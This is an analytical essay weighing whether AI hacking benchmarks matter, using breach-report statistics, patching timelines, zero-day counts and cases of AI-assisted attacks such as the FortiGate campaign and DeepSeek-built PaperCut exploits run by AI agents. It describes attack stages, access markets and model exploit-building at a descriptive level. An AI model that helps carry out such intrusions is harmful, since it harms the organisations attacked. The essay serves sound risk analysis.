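# Do AI hacking benchmarks matter because most real intrusions are simple?

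## The argument and the terms it uses

AI hacking benchmarks are sets of standard tasks that measure how well an AI model can attack computer systems. AI developers, academic groups and government institutes use them to judge how much help a model could give to criminals or hostile states. Many of the tasks are capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs), hacking puzzles that the model solves by recovering a hidden string of text. A cyber range is a bigger test in which the model has to carry an attack through many steps on a simulated network.

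Specialists disagree about how serious a warning a good score is. Critics say the tasks are easier than real operations. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that testers measure "the most bare bones fundamentals" and are very far from knowing whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, says that most tests cover isolated skills rather than a whole attack. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a measure of capability cannot show by itself how much harm will follow.

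The usual reply grants that the tasks are easy and adds that most real intrusions are easy too. The most explicit version is a November 2025 comment on the web forum LessWrong. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had just reported that a possibly state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to run much of a hacking campaign, and the forum user baybar complained that Anthropic's own tests had underrated such abilities. Another user answered that the models' lack of advanced skill provided little safety anyway, "because the lowest-hanging fruit is hanging practically on the ground". The hackers had mostly used free, standard security tools, which are not very hard to learn. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a US research organisation, reached a similar position by experiment in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. They think it reasonable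 to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

### An ordinary intrusion

An intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer system or network, and whatever the attacker does once inside. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) draws on two detailed schemes that security analysts use to describe intrusions: the seven-stage Cyberattack Chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin, and MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques seen in real attacks. Four stages are enough to describe an intrusion by a criminal after money: entry, spread, theft or encryption, and payment.

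The attacker first needs a way in, which analysts call the initial access vector. The attacker may exploit a flaw in the victim's software or use credential abuse, which means logging in with stolen, leaked or guessed passwords, keys or session tokens (data that keeps a user logged in). The attacker may also deceive somebody through a message (phishing) or an invented story told live, often over the phone (pretexting). A misconfiguration, which is an unsafe setting such as an administrator account without a second login factor, often makes entry easier.

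Even a large intrusion campaign can use simple methods. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a Russian-speaking person or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries in under six weeks. FortiGates are firewalls, which guard the border between an organisation's network and the internet. Amazon did not see the attacker exploit any flaw in the devices. Their management pages were open to the internet and protected only by weak passwords.

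The next step is lateral movement, the spread from the first compromised machine to others in the same network. The firewalls' configuration files contained more passwords and a map of the network behind them, which the attacker used alongside well-known free tools to reach other machines. At several organisations, the attacker reached Active Directory, the Windows service that manages everyone's accounts and permissions, and obtained the complete database of credentials. Commercial AI services supplied attack plans, commands and scripts throughout.

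A criminal who controls the network then copies valuable data, runs ransomware (software that encrypts the victim's files until the victim pays), or does both. The US telecoms company Verizon, which publishes a widely used yearly count of security incidents, calls an incident a breach only when investigators have confirmed that data reached an unauthorized person. The last step in Amazon's account of the FortiGate campaign is the attacker going after backup servers. This is a common preparation for ransomware, because a victim with intact backups has less reason to pay.

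Many attacks fail at the payment stage. Only 31% of the ransomware victims in Verizon's 2026 data paid, and the median payment was $139,875, according to Verdict's *AI is changing the threat landscape; organisations need to catch up* (2026). Hacking skill doesn't help much at this stage. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of the criminal underground, describes the dull work of administration, cashing out and managing customers as a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses. AI does not always fix that. Kaiser, a former senior official in the FBI's Cyber Division, told Cybersecurity Dive about a group that used AI to put together its ransomware but forgot to include a way to decrypt the files, so it had no decryption to sell to victims.

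### Four premises

Spelled out, the reply to the critics needs four things to be true.

1. Most successful intrusions are low-sophistication: they need only documented techniques and available tools, and no newly discovered flaw.
2. AI models have the skills that such intrusions need, and benchmarks show it.
3. Lack of those skills holds back some would-be attackers at present.
4. The attacks that AI adds would do substantial harm.

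Breach investigations, surveys of exposed systems and reviews of the costliest cases provide evidence on premise 1. How simple an intrusion is depends heavily on whether the flaw it uses was already public. A known vulnerability is a software flaw that was public when the attacker used it. A zero-day is one that an attacker exploits before the maker has released a fix. Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks* explains that advanced groups find or buy zero-days, while known flaws take less precision to exploit. Attackers have many known flaws to use. The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists those that have been exploited in practice in its KEV catalog, and organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical ones on that list in 2025, according to Verizon figures reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

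Benchmarks are the main evidence for premise 2. Easy tasks are a fair sample of easy intrusions, so the easiness of the tasks is a weak objection. A more serious one is that the tasks leave out things that even an easy intrusion may run into, above all people and software watching for it. Sperisen and colleagues, who otherwise support the reply, call for tests with active defenders. The way indiscriminate criminals work partly answers this objection, since they can try thousands of networks and need to succeed at only a few. The FortiGate attacker largely failed against anything beyond the most straightforward targets, and moved on. A model that solves one task in five would be a poor tool against a chosen victim, but it might be good enough for indiscriminate attacks.

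Premise 3 concerns uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. Trials with human participants measure uplift directly, and records of criminals' actual use give a rougher idea. The disagreement is sharpest on this premise. Hughes and colleagues drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, and found that low-skilled users got little out of AI coding tools because ready-made scripts already did the job. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the history of ready-made tools. "Script kiddies", attackers who run tools they do not understand, grew in number as those tools spread, and he sees AI speeding up that growth.

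Timing probably explains some of the difference. The posts that Hughes and colleagues quote run to the end of 2025 and mostly concern chatbots and coding assistants. Sperisen and colleagues tested the agents available in April 2026, which are programs that carry out a task by running commands themselves. It also matters who counts as low-skilled. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the security company CrowdStrike expects moderately resourced groups to gain the most, because less skilled operators often fail to recognise a model's mistakes. The FortiGate attacker fits that pattern. AWS rated the attacker's own ability as low to medium, enough to run standard tools but not to repair a failed exploit. So premise 3 may be true of people with some skill but not of complete beginners.

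Loss figures, and the economic and risk models based on them, bear on premise 4. John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI was doubtful in a 2025 Transformer article, *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, noting that NotPetya, potentially the costliest cyberattack in history, did $10 billion of damage and that other very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions. Kaiser worries that defenders who can easily block crude attacks could still be overwhelmed by a large number of them. The argument also has a gap, because premise 1 is about the number of intrusions and premise 4 is about harm. It hardly matters that most attacks are crude if a few skilled ones do most of the damage.

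### Three meanings of "simple"

People who call most intrusions simple may mean that the technique is common, that it takes little skill, or that good basic security would have stopped the attack. The FortiGate campaign was simple in all three senses, which makes it the clearest real case for the argument but a poor guide to other cases.

An attack on a known vulnerability can be simple to prevent but hard to develop. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, a study from Anthropic, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to flaws that were already public. Once a fix exists, an organisation can often prevent these attacks by installing it. But somebody first has to build a working exploit. One way is to compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what the fix changed, which has historically been slow work for specialists. In a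 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit. Once one person has built an exploit and shared it, the next attacker needs hardly any skill. A table of entry routes doesn't distinguish between these two attackers.

Pretexting, such as talking an employee out of a password over the phone, may need no technical knowledge, but it takes nerve and a convincing manner, which CTFs don't measure.

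In Premise 1, "simple" has to mean "takes little skill", but much of the evidence is about something else. Counts of entry routes show which routes are common, not how much skill they take. When investigators conclude that a second login factor would have stopped an attack, they learn about the victim's defenses but may still know very little about the attacker's skill.

### Which models the argument is about

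The argument took shape when AI models had roughly mid-level skill, meaning they could carry out, adapt and combine documented techniques but not find new flaws in hardened software. Some were less skilled, such as the Gemini model that Rodriguez and colleagues tested in 2025, which solved 11 of 50 challenges. In June of that year, Anthropic reported that models failed almost completely at multistage attacks on test networks unless they had a purpose-built toolkit. Its Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, could re-enact the 2017 data theft from the credit bureau Equifax in simulation, using the same known flaw, but it succeeded in only two of five attempts in Anthropic's tests. Critics could fairly call these skills limited, and proponents of the argument replied that limited skill was enough.

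Leading models have since gone well past that level. Xiao and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model, the security fixes for 21 recent flaws in the core of Windows. It built eight complete exploits, each turning an ordinary user's account into full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) rated the same model as perhaps comparable to an elite security researcher at finding flaws. Such a model is a reason to worry even if most intrusions are not simple.

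Schneier's view changed as the models improved. In 2025 he told Transformer that he was not worried, and that the results of early experiments in using an AI to break into a network were "not great". By July 2026 he was writing that most current AI systems, not only the leading ones, can carry out attacks automatically.

The argument now mainly concerns models that are cheap, on sale to anyone, or open-weight, meaning the developer has published the model's parameters and people can run it on their own machines. Sperisen and colleagues used Claude models that any customer could buy. For under $20 in total, the models solved every CTF in a set, including the harder ones that had defeated almost all of RAND's human participants when they had only chatbots from 2025 to help them.

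Open-weight models are the harder problem because no company can refuse a user's request or close an account. Hughes and colleagues found that safeguards on the mainstream chatbots did frustrate forum users, who turned to open models and found them slower and much less useful. The safeguards therefore protect only as long as open models stay weak. Lukošiūtė and Swanda conceded in January 2025 that they might become more concerned about novices if an open-weight model without safety training did far better on their test. Schneier goes too far in already calling small open models just as good as the leading ones, at least for building exploits, since even Anthropic's best publicly sold model completed none on the Windows test.

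They may not need to be as good, though. At the end of August 2026, GreyNoise (2026), a company that monitors attacks across the internet, observed an attacker using a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights. The attacker built exploits for two flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program, four days after PaperCut published its security advisory. Hundreds of AI agents then broke into systems at 395 identified organisations in about two days. The agents gained full control of the network at only 12 of these organisations, though the attacker was slow to follow up some break-ins.

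## How attackers get in, according to breach investigations

The most direct evidence on premise 1 comes from investigators who work backwards through logs and infected machines to find out how an intruder got in and what happened next. The standard references are two yearly reports based on this work, one from Verizon and one from Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary. In both, exploited software flaws are now the most common way in, ahead of phishing and stolen passwords. This is evidence against the popular version of premise 1, in which attackers mostly trick people and log in.

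### How the two reports are made

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* combines records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensics firms, police forces and insurance brokers, with Verizon's own investigations and publicly disclosed incidents. For each case, Verizon's analysts use a common vocabulary to record who acted, what they did, what they did it to and what damage followed. The report covers the twelve months to the end of October 2025 and contains more than 31,000 security incidents, of which more than 22,000 were breaches, the most in any of its 19 editions. The figures on entry exclude breaches that came from employees' mistakes or misuse of their own access, which leaves about 20,000.

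Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of the company's own investigations in 2025. Mandiant's consultants examine the victims' systems themselves and apply one set of definitions, so their categories should be more consistent than Verizon's. However, the report's view is narrower because it includes only cases that clients brought to Mandiant. Its percentages cover only investigations in which the consultants could identify how the attackers got in.

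| How the attacker got in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Live deception | 6% (pretexting) | 11% (voice phishing) |
| Stolen credentials | 13% (credential abuse) | 9% |
| Access that another intruder had already gained (prior compromise) | not listed | 10% |
| Malicious or hacked website | not listed | 8% |
| Insider | left out | 6% |
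| Break-in at a supplier or partner | counted separately | 5% |
| Other | not listed | 13% |

The exploitation figures in the top row are close, but the trends differ. Exploitation has topped Mandiant's list for six years in a row. In Verizon's data, it rose from 20% to 31% in a single year and took first place from credential abuse, which fell from 22% to 13%.

The lower entries on the two lists are hard to compare. Email phishing has dropped steadily in Mandiant's data, from 22% in 2022 to 6%, while Verizon's phishing figure has barely moved. Mandiant also has a category for prior compromise, where one group of attackers uses a foothold that another group established, but this category doesn't show how the first group got in. In such cases that ended in ransomware, the first group had most often used a hacked or malicious website.

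### Counting rules

Mandiant describes a criminal group, UNC3944, that phones company help desks, poses as an employee and asks for a password reset. If that works, the group logs in with the new password. An analyst could reasonably classify the break-in as either deception or use of stolen credentials. In 2026, Verizon added this kind of deception, called pretexting, to its list of entry vectors, and some cases that it would have counted as credential abuse are now counted as pretexting.

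Verizon's report gives three figures for credential abuse. It is 13% when Verizon counts only the first step of each breach and uses its new list of categories. Under the previous year's list it would have been 16%, so about a third of the apparent fall from 22% comes from the change in categories. When Verizon counts every breach in which the attacker used somebody else's credentials at any point, the figure is 39%, higher than for any other technique it tracks as a way in. Counting exploitation at any point raises its figure only from 31% to 32%. Attackers apparently use exploits mainly to get in, but use credentials both to get in and at later stages of the breach.

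Two other security companies report very different figures, and much of the difference comes from how attack methods are grouped. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 750 major incidents that the company's Unit 42 team handled in 2025, and attributes 65% of initial access to "identity-based techniques". This broad category includes phishing, stolen credentials, brute force (automated password guessing) and insiders, according to Help Net Security's *One stolen credential is all it takes to compromise everything* (2026). Exploited vulnerabilities account for only 22%, according to Palo Alto Networks' press release, *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026).

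Sophos (2026), a British security company, traced 67% of its cases to identity-related causes and 16% to exploitation. Its identity category is even broader because, according to ITECS's *Sophos Active Adversary Report 2026*, it also includes abuse of trusted relationships between organisations.

Under the same grouping, Verizon's phishing, credential abuse and pretexting total 35%, slightly more than exploitation. Mandiant's two kinds of phishing, stolen credentials and insiders total 32%, the same as exploitation. Verizon's data could therefore support a headline naming either identity or exploitation as the main way in, depending on whether the identity categories are combined.

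Some disagreement remains after regrouping, because exploitation is a fairly well-defined category and the figures for it still range from 16% to 32%. The dates don't explain the gap. Sophos's 661 cases date from November 2024 to October 2025, according to BusinessDay's *Identity flaws drive 67% of cyber incidents, Sophos finds* (2026), and Verizon covers the same twelve months. Exploitation's share also fell at Sophos, from about 22% of its 2024 cases (Sophos, 2025), while it rose at Verizon. The remaining explanation is that each company sees break-ins at a different set of victims.

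### Whose break-ins get counted

Someone has to decide that an attack justifies paying for an investigation. Palo Alto's cases came from large organisations whose own security teams had asked for help. Some of Sophos's cases come from customers whose networks it already monitors, and those networks may be better patched than most. A small firm that wipes its machines and restores a backup may never appear in any consultancy's files.

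Verizon covers a wider range of breaches than Mandiant. The size of the victim organisation is known in only about a third of Verizon's cases, and 94% of those victims had no more than 1,000 employees. The two caseloads also differ in ransomware, which played a part in 48% of the breaches Verizon covers but only 13% of Mandiant's investigations.

This selection probably makes attackers look more skilled than they are on average, at least in the consultancies' figures, because crude attacks on small victims are the least likely to be investigated.

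The share of intrusions that begin with an exploit also varies widely by region, target and industry. Attackers got in through exploits in 51% of Mandiant's cases in Europe, the Middle East and Africa but 28% in the Americas. In the Asia-Pacific region the share fell from 64% to 33% in one year, which suggests small numbers of cases or a few big campaigns. In attacks on cloud services, exploits accounted for 6% of cases and voice phishing, the most common method, for 23%. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) puts exploitation at 38% in manufacturing and 20% in healthcare.

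Verizon's jump from 20% to 31% needs particular care because the company changed how it gathers data. Its contributors change every year, and in 2026 it added new ones and expanded its bulk collection of data on ransomware gangs and on large public extortion and espionage campaigns. A single campaign can add many breaches that all began with the same flaw. In 2025, for instance, attackers using the extortion brand CL0P exploited a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use to run their finances and operations, and then sent ransom demands to the victims. The malware from that campaign was the most common in Mandiant's investigations that year.

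Some of the increase may therefore come from better coverage of mass campaigns, which would shrink the shares of phishing and credential abuse even if criminals used them as often as before. Verizon gives a margin of error of under one percentage point for breaches, but that covers only chance variation in the sample. It acknowledges that ransomware may be overrepresented because data on it is so plentiful, and warns that gangs' own announcements include recycled and invented victims. Still, Mandiant reached nearly the same figure from its own casework, so Verizon's methods are unlikely to be the only reason exploitation leads.

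Both companies leave unknown entry vectors out of their percentages, which assumes that unexplained break-ins resemble the explained ones. They probably differ, because skilled attackers can outlast the evidence of how they got in. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary by the head of Mandiant's consulting business (Kutscher, 2026), describes spies who stayed hidden in network equipment for nearly 400 days. Organisations that keep logs for the usual 90 days cannot find out how such an intruder got in. Leaving out these attackers makes intrusions look simpler than they are.

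A login with a valid password leaves investigators little evidence. Mandiant typically files a case under stolen credentials when the login is the first sign of an attack, and Verizon says it is often unknown how attackers obtained the credentials used in the simplest web attacks it tracks. Attackers may have stolen some of those passwords in a careful operation and bought others from a criminal marketplace.

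Even among Verizon's explained breaches, the four listed routes cover only 66%. Verizon's separate ranking of attack techniques has a large "Other" category for hacking and malware that its analysts know occurred but could not classify. Such attacks probably account for part of the remaining 34%.

### The market in stolen passwords and ready-made access

Attackers who cannot break into an organisation themselves can buy access from someone who has. Some criminals sell stolen passwords and session tokens, often collected by infostealers, malicious programs that copy those saved on an infected computer. Others, called initial access brokers, sell a working way into a named or described organisation.

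Verizon examined brokers' advertisements and found that access through an ordinary user's account typically cost about $700, and through an administrator's account about $1,300. Of the offers with a known connection type, 44% were for a VPN, which lets staff reach the company network from outside, and tools for controlling a computer remotely came next. Some sellers were still offering access through two well-known sets of flaws in Microsoft's email server two to three years after the flaws were disclosed.

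It is harder to show how many attacks begin with a purchase. Verizon checked ransomware victims against records of leaked credentials and found that 73% had a leak within the previous year. In half of those cases, a leak had occurred in the 95 days before the attack became public. These figures do not establish that the leaks led to the attacks, because small organisations in the same data had a median of seven leaks a year and larger ones about 20. With leaks that frequent, many victims would have had one in any given 95 days by coincidence.

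Mandiant's evidence is more direct, because its investigators can see two different groups at work in the same network. They found this division of labour in 9% of their 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022. In ransomware cases, prior compromise was the most common way in (30%, twice its 2024 share), followed by exploits (27%) and brute force (20%). A survey by Sophos (2026) attributes 79% of ransomware attacks to compromised identities, but it relies on what IT and security managers in 17 countries believe happened, which is weaker evidence than an investigation.

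According to Mandiant's report, the median time between one group's earliest activity in a network and the hand-off of access to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. That is too little time to advertise the access, negotiate a price and sell it. Instead, the second group arranges in advance for its malware to be delivered, and the first group's program installs it automatically. The second group's members may not touch the network until later. In one 2025 case, the hand-off came after 70 minutes, and another 45 minutes passed before anyone started exploring the network.

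The 22 seconds mostly reflects standing arrangements between established criminals, so it is a poor measure of how easily a newcomer can buy access. Mandiant describes three kinds of deal. In the first, a broker advertises networks it has already broken into. In the second, a ransomware group advertises for partners and offers them a share of the profits, typically 20–50%. In the third, two groups work together on terms that outsiders rarely learn. A beginner with $700 can buy from a broker but would have little to offer in the other two kinds of deal.

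An attacker who buys access can also rent the ransomware. RansomHub, a service that shut down in April 2025, asked its customers for a $5,000 deposit and let them keep 90% of any ransom. But the attacker still has to do the work inside the network, from collecting more passwords to destroying the backups. Little of this work is original. In its ransomware cases, Mandiant saw commercial and legitimate tools, such as file archivers and network scanners, much more often than malware. In a subset of incidents that Verizon could study closely, most attackers did not exploit a flaw to gain higher privileges, and extracting passwords from a Windows computer's memory was among the most common methods.

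Standard techniques can succeed or fail depending on how alert the defenders are, as one of Mandiant's cases illustrates. An employee looking for a popular program for connecting to remote computers followed a malicious advertisement and downloaded a doctored copy. The group behind the advertisement, whose technique Mandiant calls neither novel nor sophisticated, passed the access to a ransomware gang, which spread through the network, stole a large amount of customer data and encrypted the systems. While Mandiant was still helping with the recovery, the same group got in again through another doctored program and passed this access to a second gang. By then the victim's security team was alert, and it stopped the second gang within two hours of its arrival.

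The market therefore makes entry the cheapest part of many intrusions, which affects how to interpret an AI system's hacking scores. An AI agent that only finds a way in saves a criminal roughly the price of a broker's listing. It would help the criminal more if it could take a purchased login and carry the attack through to the backups, because the market doesn't sell that work for $700.

### How far premise 1 holds

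Anyone who wants to test premise 1 has to infer skill from these records of technique.

Verizon comes closest to measuring skill when it sorts breaches into broad patterns. The simplest pattern, Basic Web Application Attacks, which Verizon compares to finding that somebody left the door open, makes up only 10% of breaches. System Intrusion, which covers more complex attacks that combine hacking and malware, makes up 61%, up from 36% two editions earlier. These figures are weaker evidence against premise 1 than they appear, because "complex" here means that the attack had several stages, and a criminal can carry out several stages with familiar tools. Ransomware appears in 77% of System Intrusion cases, and the FortiGate campaign, in which a person or group of modest ability used weak passwords and free tools, would fit the pattern well.

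Palo Alto's report is weak evidence about attackers' skill, although one sentence in it seems to support premise 1 directly: "Most breaches were enabled by exposure, not attacker sophistication." The report bases this on cases it investigated, over 90% of which involved preventable gaps that materially helped the attacker, such as poor monitoring or excessive trust in user accounts. But Palo Alto also examined more than 680,000 cloud identities and found excessive permissions on 99% of them. If nearly every organisation has such gaps, investigators will find them after skilled attacks as well as unskilled ones. The company also sells products that close these gaps. Kutscher's similar remark, that the vast majority of successful intrusions stem from "fundamental human and systemic failures", has the same limitation.

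The exploitation figures cover the widest range of skill. The flaws that Mandiant saw exploited most often in 2025 were zero-days, which somebody had to discover, but other attackers used them too. At least four groups probably exploited a flaw in SAP's NetWeaver business software before a fix existed, and Mandiant's colleagues at Google tracked six more that used it afterwards. All of these groups' attacks count as exploitation. Ransomware offers clearer examples of simple intrusions. Akira and Qilin were the two ransomware brands that listed the most victims in 2025. One group that deploys Akira gets in through known vulnerabilities in network equipment, and one that deploys Qilin uses stolen or guessed VPN passwords.

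A very pessimistic assumption puts a rough limit on how wrong premise 1 could be about entry. If every exploited flaw in the table was a zero-day that the attacker had personally discovered, 69% of Verizon's breaches and 68% of Mandiant's cases would still have begun some other way. The true figures could be somewhat lower, because an entry through a supplier or an earlier intruder may trace back to an exploit, and because the unexplained cases are missing. Even so, most recorded intrusions probably did not require the attacker to find a new flaw to get in.

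Premise 1 holds on that narrow reading. The claim that attackers get in mostly through phishing and passwords is a different one, and it is out of date as a general description. Those routes, including pretexting, start about a third of breaches in Verizon's data, although they are still the main routes in data from Palo Alto and Sophos. The evidence is thinner for the rest of the premise, that documented techniques and available tools are enough for a whole intrusion, because the figures in the table cover only the point of entry.

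## Known flaws and weak settings: how common they are and how long they last

Verizon and Mandiant both rank exploited software flaws as the most common way attackers get in, but neither breaks its figure down by the age of the flaw. Mandiant counts entry through any flaw that has a CVE identifier (the public reference number for a disclosed flaw), whether the flaw is old or new. Premise 1 requires that attackers rely mostly on known vulnerabilities. The evidence on whether they do comes from network scans, sensors that log attack attempts and yearly counts of zero-days, which seem at first to contradict each other.

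### How long known flaws stay open

Verizon combined scan results from more than 13,000 organisations and counted only flaws listed in the KEV catalog by the end of 2025. Organisations had fully fixed 26% of the flaws they had, down from 38% a year earlier. They had left 16% untouched and fixed the other 58% on some machines but not others. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Since most of these flaws were never fully fixed, that median must cover only the ones that were, and it understates how long a typical flaw lasts.

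Verizon's other dataset, more than a billion scan records from the security company Qualys, counts each flaw on each machine as a separate instance. In 2025, 35% of instances were still open 28 days after detection, compared with 27% in 2024. The share still open eventually levels off at about 9%, or 47 million instances that Verizon expects nobody to deal with soon.

These numbers look much better than 26% because they count fixed instances rather than fully fixed flaws. An organisation that patches 99 of its 100 servers has closed 99 instances but has not fully fixed the flaw. The 26% figure is closer to an attacker's point of view, since one unpatched server may be enough to get in.

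Organisations do not seem to have become careless. The median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11. The instances in the Qualys data grew from 68.7 million in 2022 to 527.3 million in 2025, although the number of organisations stayed about the same. Verizon's totals imply that about 45% of instances were still open at day 28 in 2022, so the 2025 figure is a setback after two years of improvement. In 2025, some organisations closed a total of 63.7 million instances before CISA listed the flaws, which was more than in 2024 but a smaller share of all instances (12%, down from 17%).

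The share of instances still open after seven days has hardly changed, staying at 60–70% in every year that Verizon studied. Verizon wonders whether this is close to the practical limit on how fast organizations can fix flaws. Attackers often need less than a week. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began exploiting in the third quarter of 2026, and exploitation began three days after disclosure on average (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The comparison is rough because Verizon counts from when a scanner detects the flaw, while Rapid7 counts from disclosure. But it suggests that an attacker who waits for a flaw to become public will still find many vulnerable machines.

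The US government has responded with shorter deadlines. CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04 (June 2026), which applies to federal civilian agencies but not private companies, requires agencies to rank flaws by four criteria: whether the machine is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Agencies must fix a flaw that meets all four within three days and check the machine for signs of a break-in, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Earlier deadlines averaged two to three weeks. In Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026), Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet the three-day deadline.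 Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new deadlines, according to Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

CISA's four criteria also describe fairly well the flaws that suit a low-skilled attacker. When CISA analysed the systems of one large agency, only 1% of the vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group. That figure comes from a single agency and counts all its vulnerabilities, including many that nobody has ever exploited, but it is still a useful check on Verizon's 47 million open instances. Scanners look inside networks as well as at their edges, so many of those instances are on machines that an outsider cannot reach, where they would help an attacker with lateral movement but not with getting in.

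### Old flaws under daily attack

An open flaw does little harm if nobody attacks it. To find out which flaws attackers still use, Verizon worked with the security company Empirical Security, which records exploitation attempts. The KEV catalog listed 1,526 flaws in February 2026, and the records showed attempts against 991 of them in the previous twelve months. Attackers may not have tried to exploit the other 535, or the sensors may not have been able to detect the attempts.

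Verizon then sorted the 991 flaws by how often attackers tried them. Nearly half were in a group that attackers tried on 96% of days on average. Only 20% of that group had entered the public CVE database in 2024 or 2025. The other 80%, a little under 400 flaws, were older, so organisations had already had about two years or more to patch them.

This is the best evidence that attackers keep using old flaws, but a few attackers can produce daily activity. For example, Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that his company, VulnCheck, set up deliberately vulnerable copies of OpenEMR, a free medical records program, in seven countries. In 23 days, these copies recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, all from 12 internet addresses. Attackers began using five of the flaws within 24 hours of each getting its CVE identifier.

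None of the eight flaws is in CISA's catalog, so Verizon's figures, which use that catalog, leave out some flaws that attackers are using. The gap may be large. CISA's catalog had 1,814 entries by 5 December 2026, according to *CISA KEV remediation deadlines* from the unofficial tracker 0dayNews. That is fewer than 300 additions in about ten months, whereas VulnCheck added nearly 500 to its own list in the first half of the year.

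Attackers also lose interest in flaws over time. Verizon modelled about 1,000 flaws over six years and estimated the chance that a flaw would be attacked again in the next 30 days. The chance fell by about half once a flaw had gone 30 days without an attack, by half again at 90 days, and by half again at around nine months. After a year it was about the same as for a flaw that nobody had ever exploited. Verizon attributes this to the work of building exploits and scanning for targets, which attackers can only do for so many flaws at once. It adds that AI tools could change this. If they do, attackers could exploit many neglected flaws again without discovering any new ones.

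### Zero-days and the figure of minus seven days

Mandiant's widely quoted mean time-to-exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. A negative number means that, on average, attackers began exploiting a flaw before its maker released a patch. This average alone does not show that attackers now work mostly with zero-days.

The figure cannot support that conclusion because it averages over flaws, not attacks. For example, *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a community manager's summary on a Google security forum, describes how Mandiant took 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023 and sorted them by when exploitation began. Attackers had used 97 of them as zero-days and 41 only after a patch existed. Each flaw counts once, however many organizations attackers used it against, and a flaw disclosed in 2019 is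 left out even if attackers tried it every day in 2023.

A mean can also be far from the typical case. If attackers first exploited nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth flaw 100 days before it, the mean would be about minus seven days, even though nine of the ten were known vulnerabilities. But most of the flaws in Mandiant's 2023 set were zero-days, so a few extreme cases probably don't fully explain the negative averages.

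Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, *Look What You Made Us Patch*, 2026). Just over half were in products for end users, such as phones, browsers and desktop operating systems. Google attributed 42 of the 90, including 18 to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). Charrier and colleagues link nine to criminals seeking money, and only two of those nine to operations that led to ransomware. The count misses zero-days that nobody noticed, and Google thinks poor monitoring of network devices hides some.

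VulnCheck, which covers a broader set of flaws, found 884 with first evidence of exploitation in 2025. Attackers had exploited 29% of them on or before the day the CVE entry appeared, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). The 29% overstates the share of zero-days, because some makers had published a warning before the flaw got its CVE entry. In the first half of 2026 the share fell to 23%, and the median gap between a flaw's publication and its arrival on VulnCheck's list was 80 days, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports. So when attackers first exploit a flaw, it is usually already public. Much of the difference from Mandiant's 2023 result is probably due to VulnCheck including flaws from earlier years.

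AI tools have begun to find flaws in large numbers, which could change this balance. VulnCheck counted 1,061 published flaws that people had found with AI help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is about the same rate as for other flaws. This is mildly reassuring, but the count is likely to miss flaws that criminals find with AI, because they have no reason to publish them and credit the model.

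### Flaws, attempts and breaches

The same flaw can appear in both sets of records at different times. In July 2025, at least two groups were exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server, a program for sharing documents within an organisation, before Microsoft released its patches. Mandiant's colleagues at Google saw three more groups start afterwards. A count of new flaws includes this flaw once, as a zero-day, but a log of attack attempts may still record it years later, when it is no longer a zero-day.

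Old flaws could also account for most attempted attacks even if most breaches come from newer ones. Before a patch exists, an attack can work on every exposed machine that runs the software. Years later, the same attack fails almost everywhere, but repeating it takes so little effort that an attacker can leave it running.

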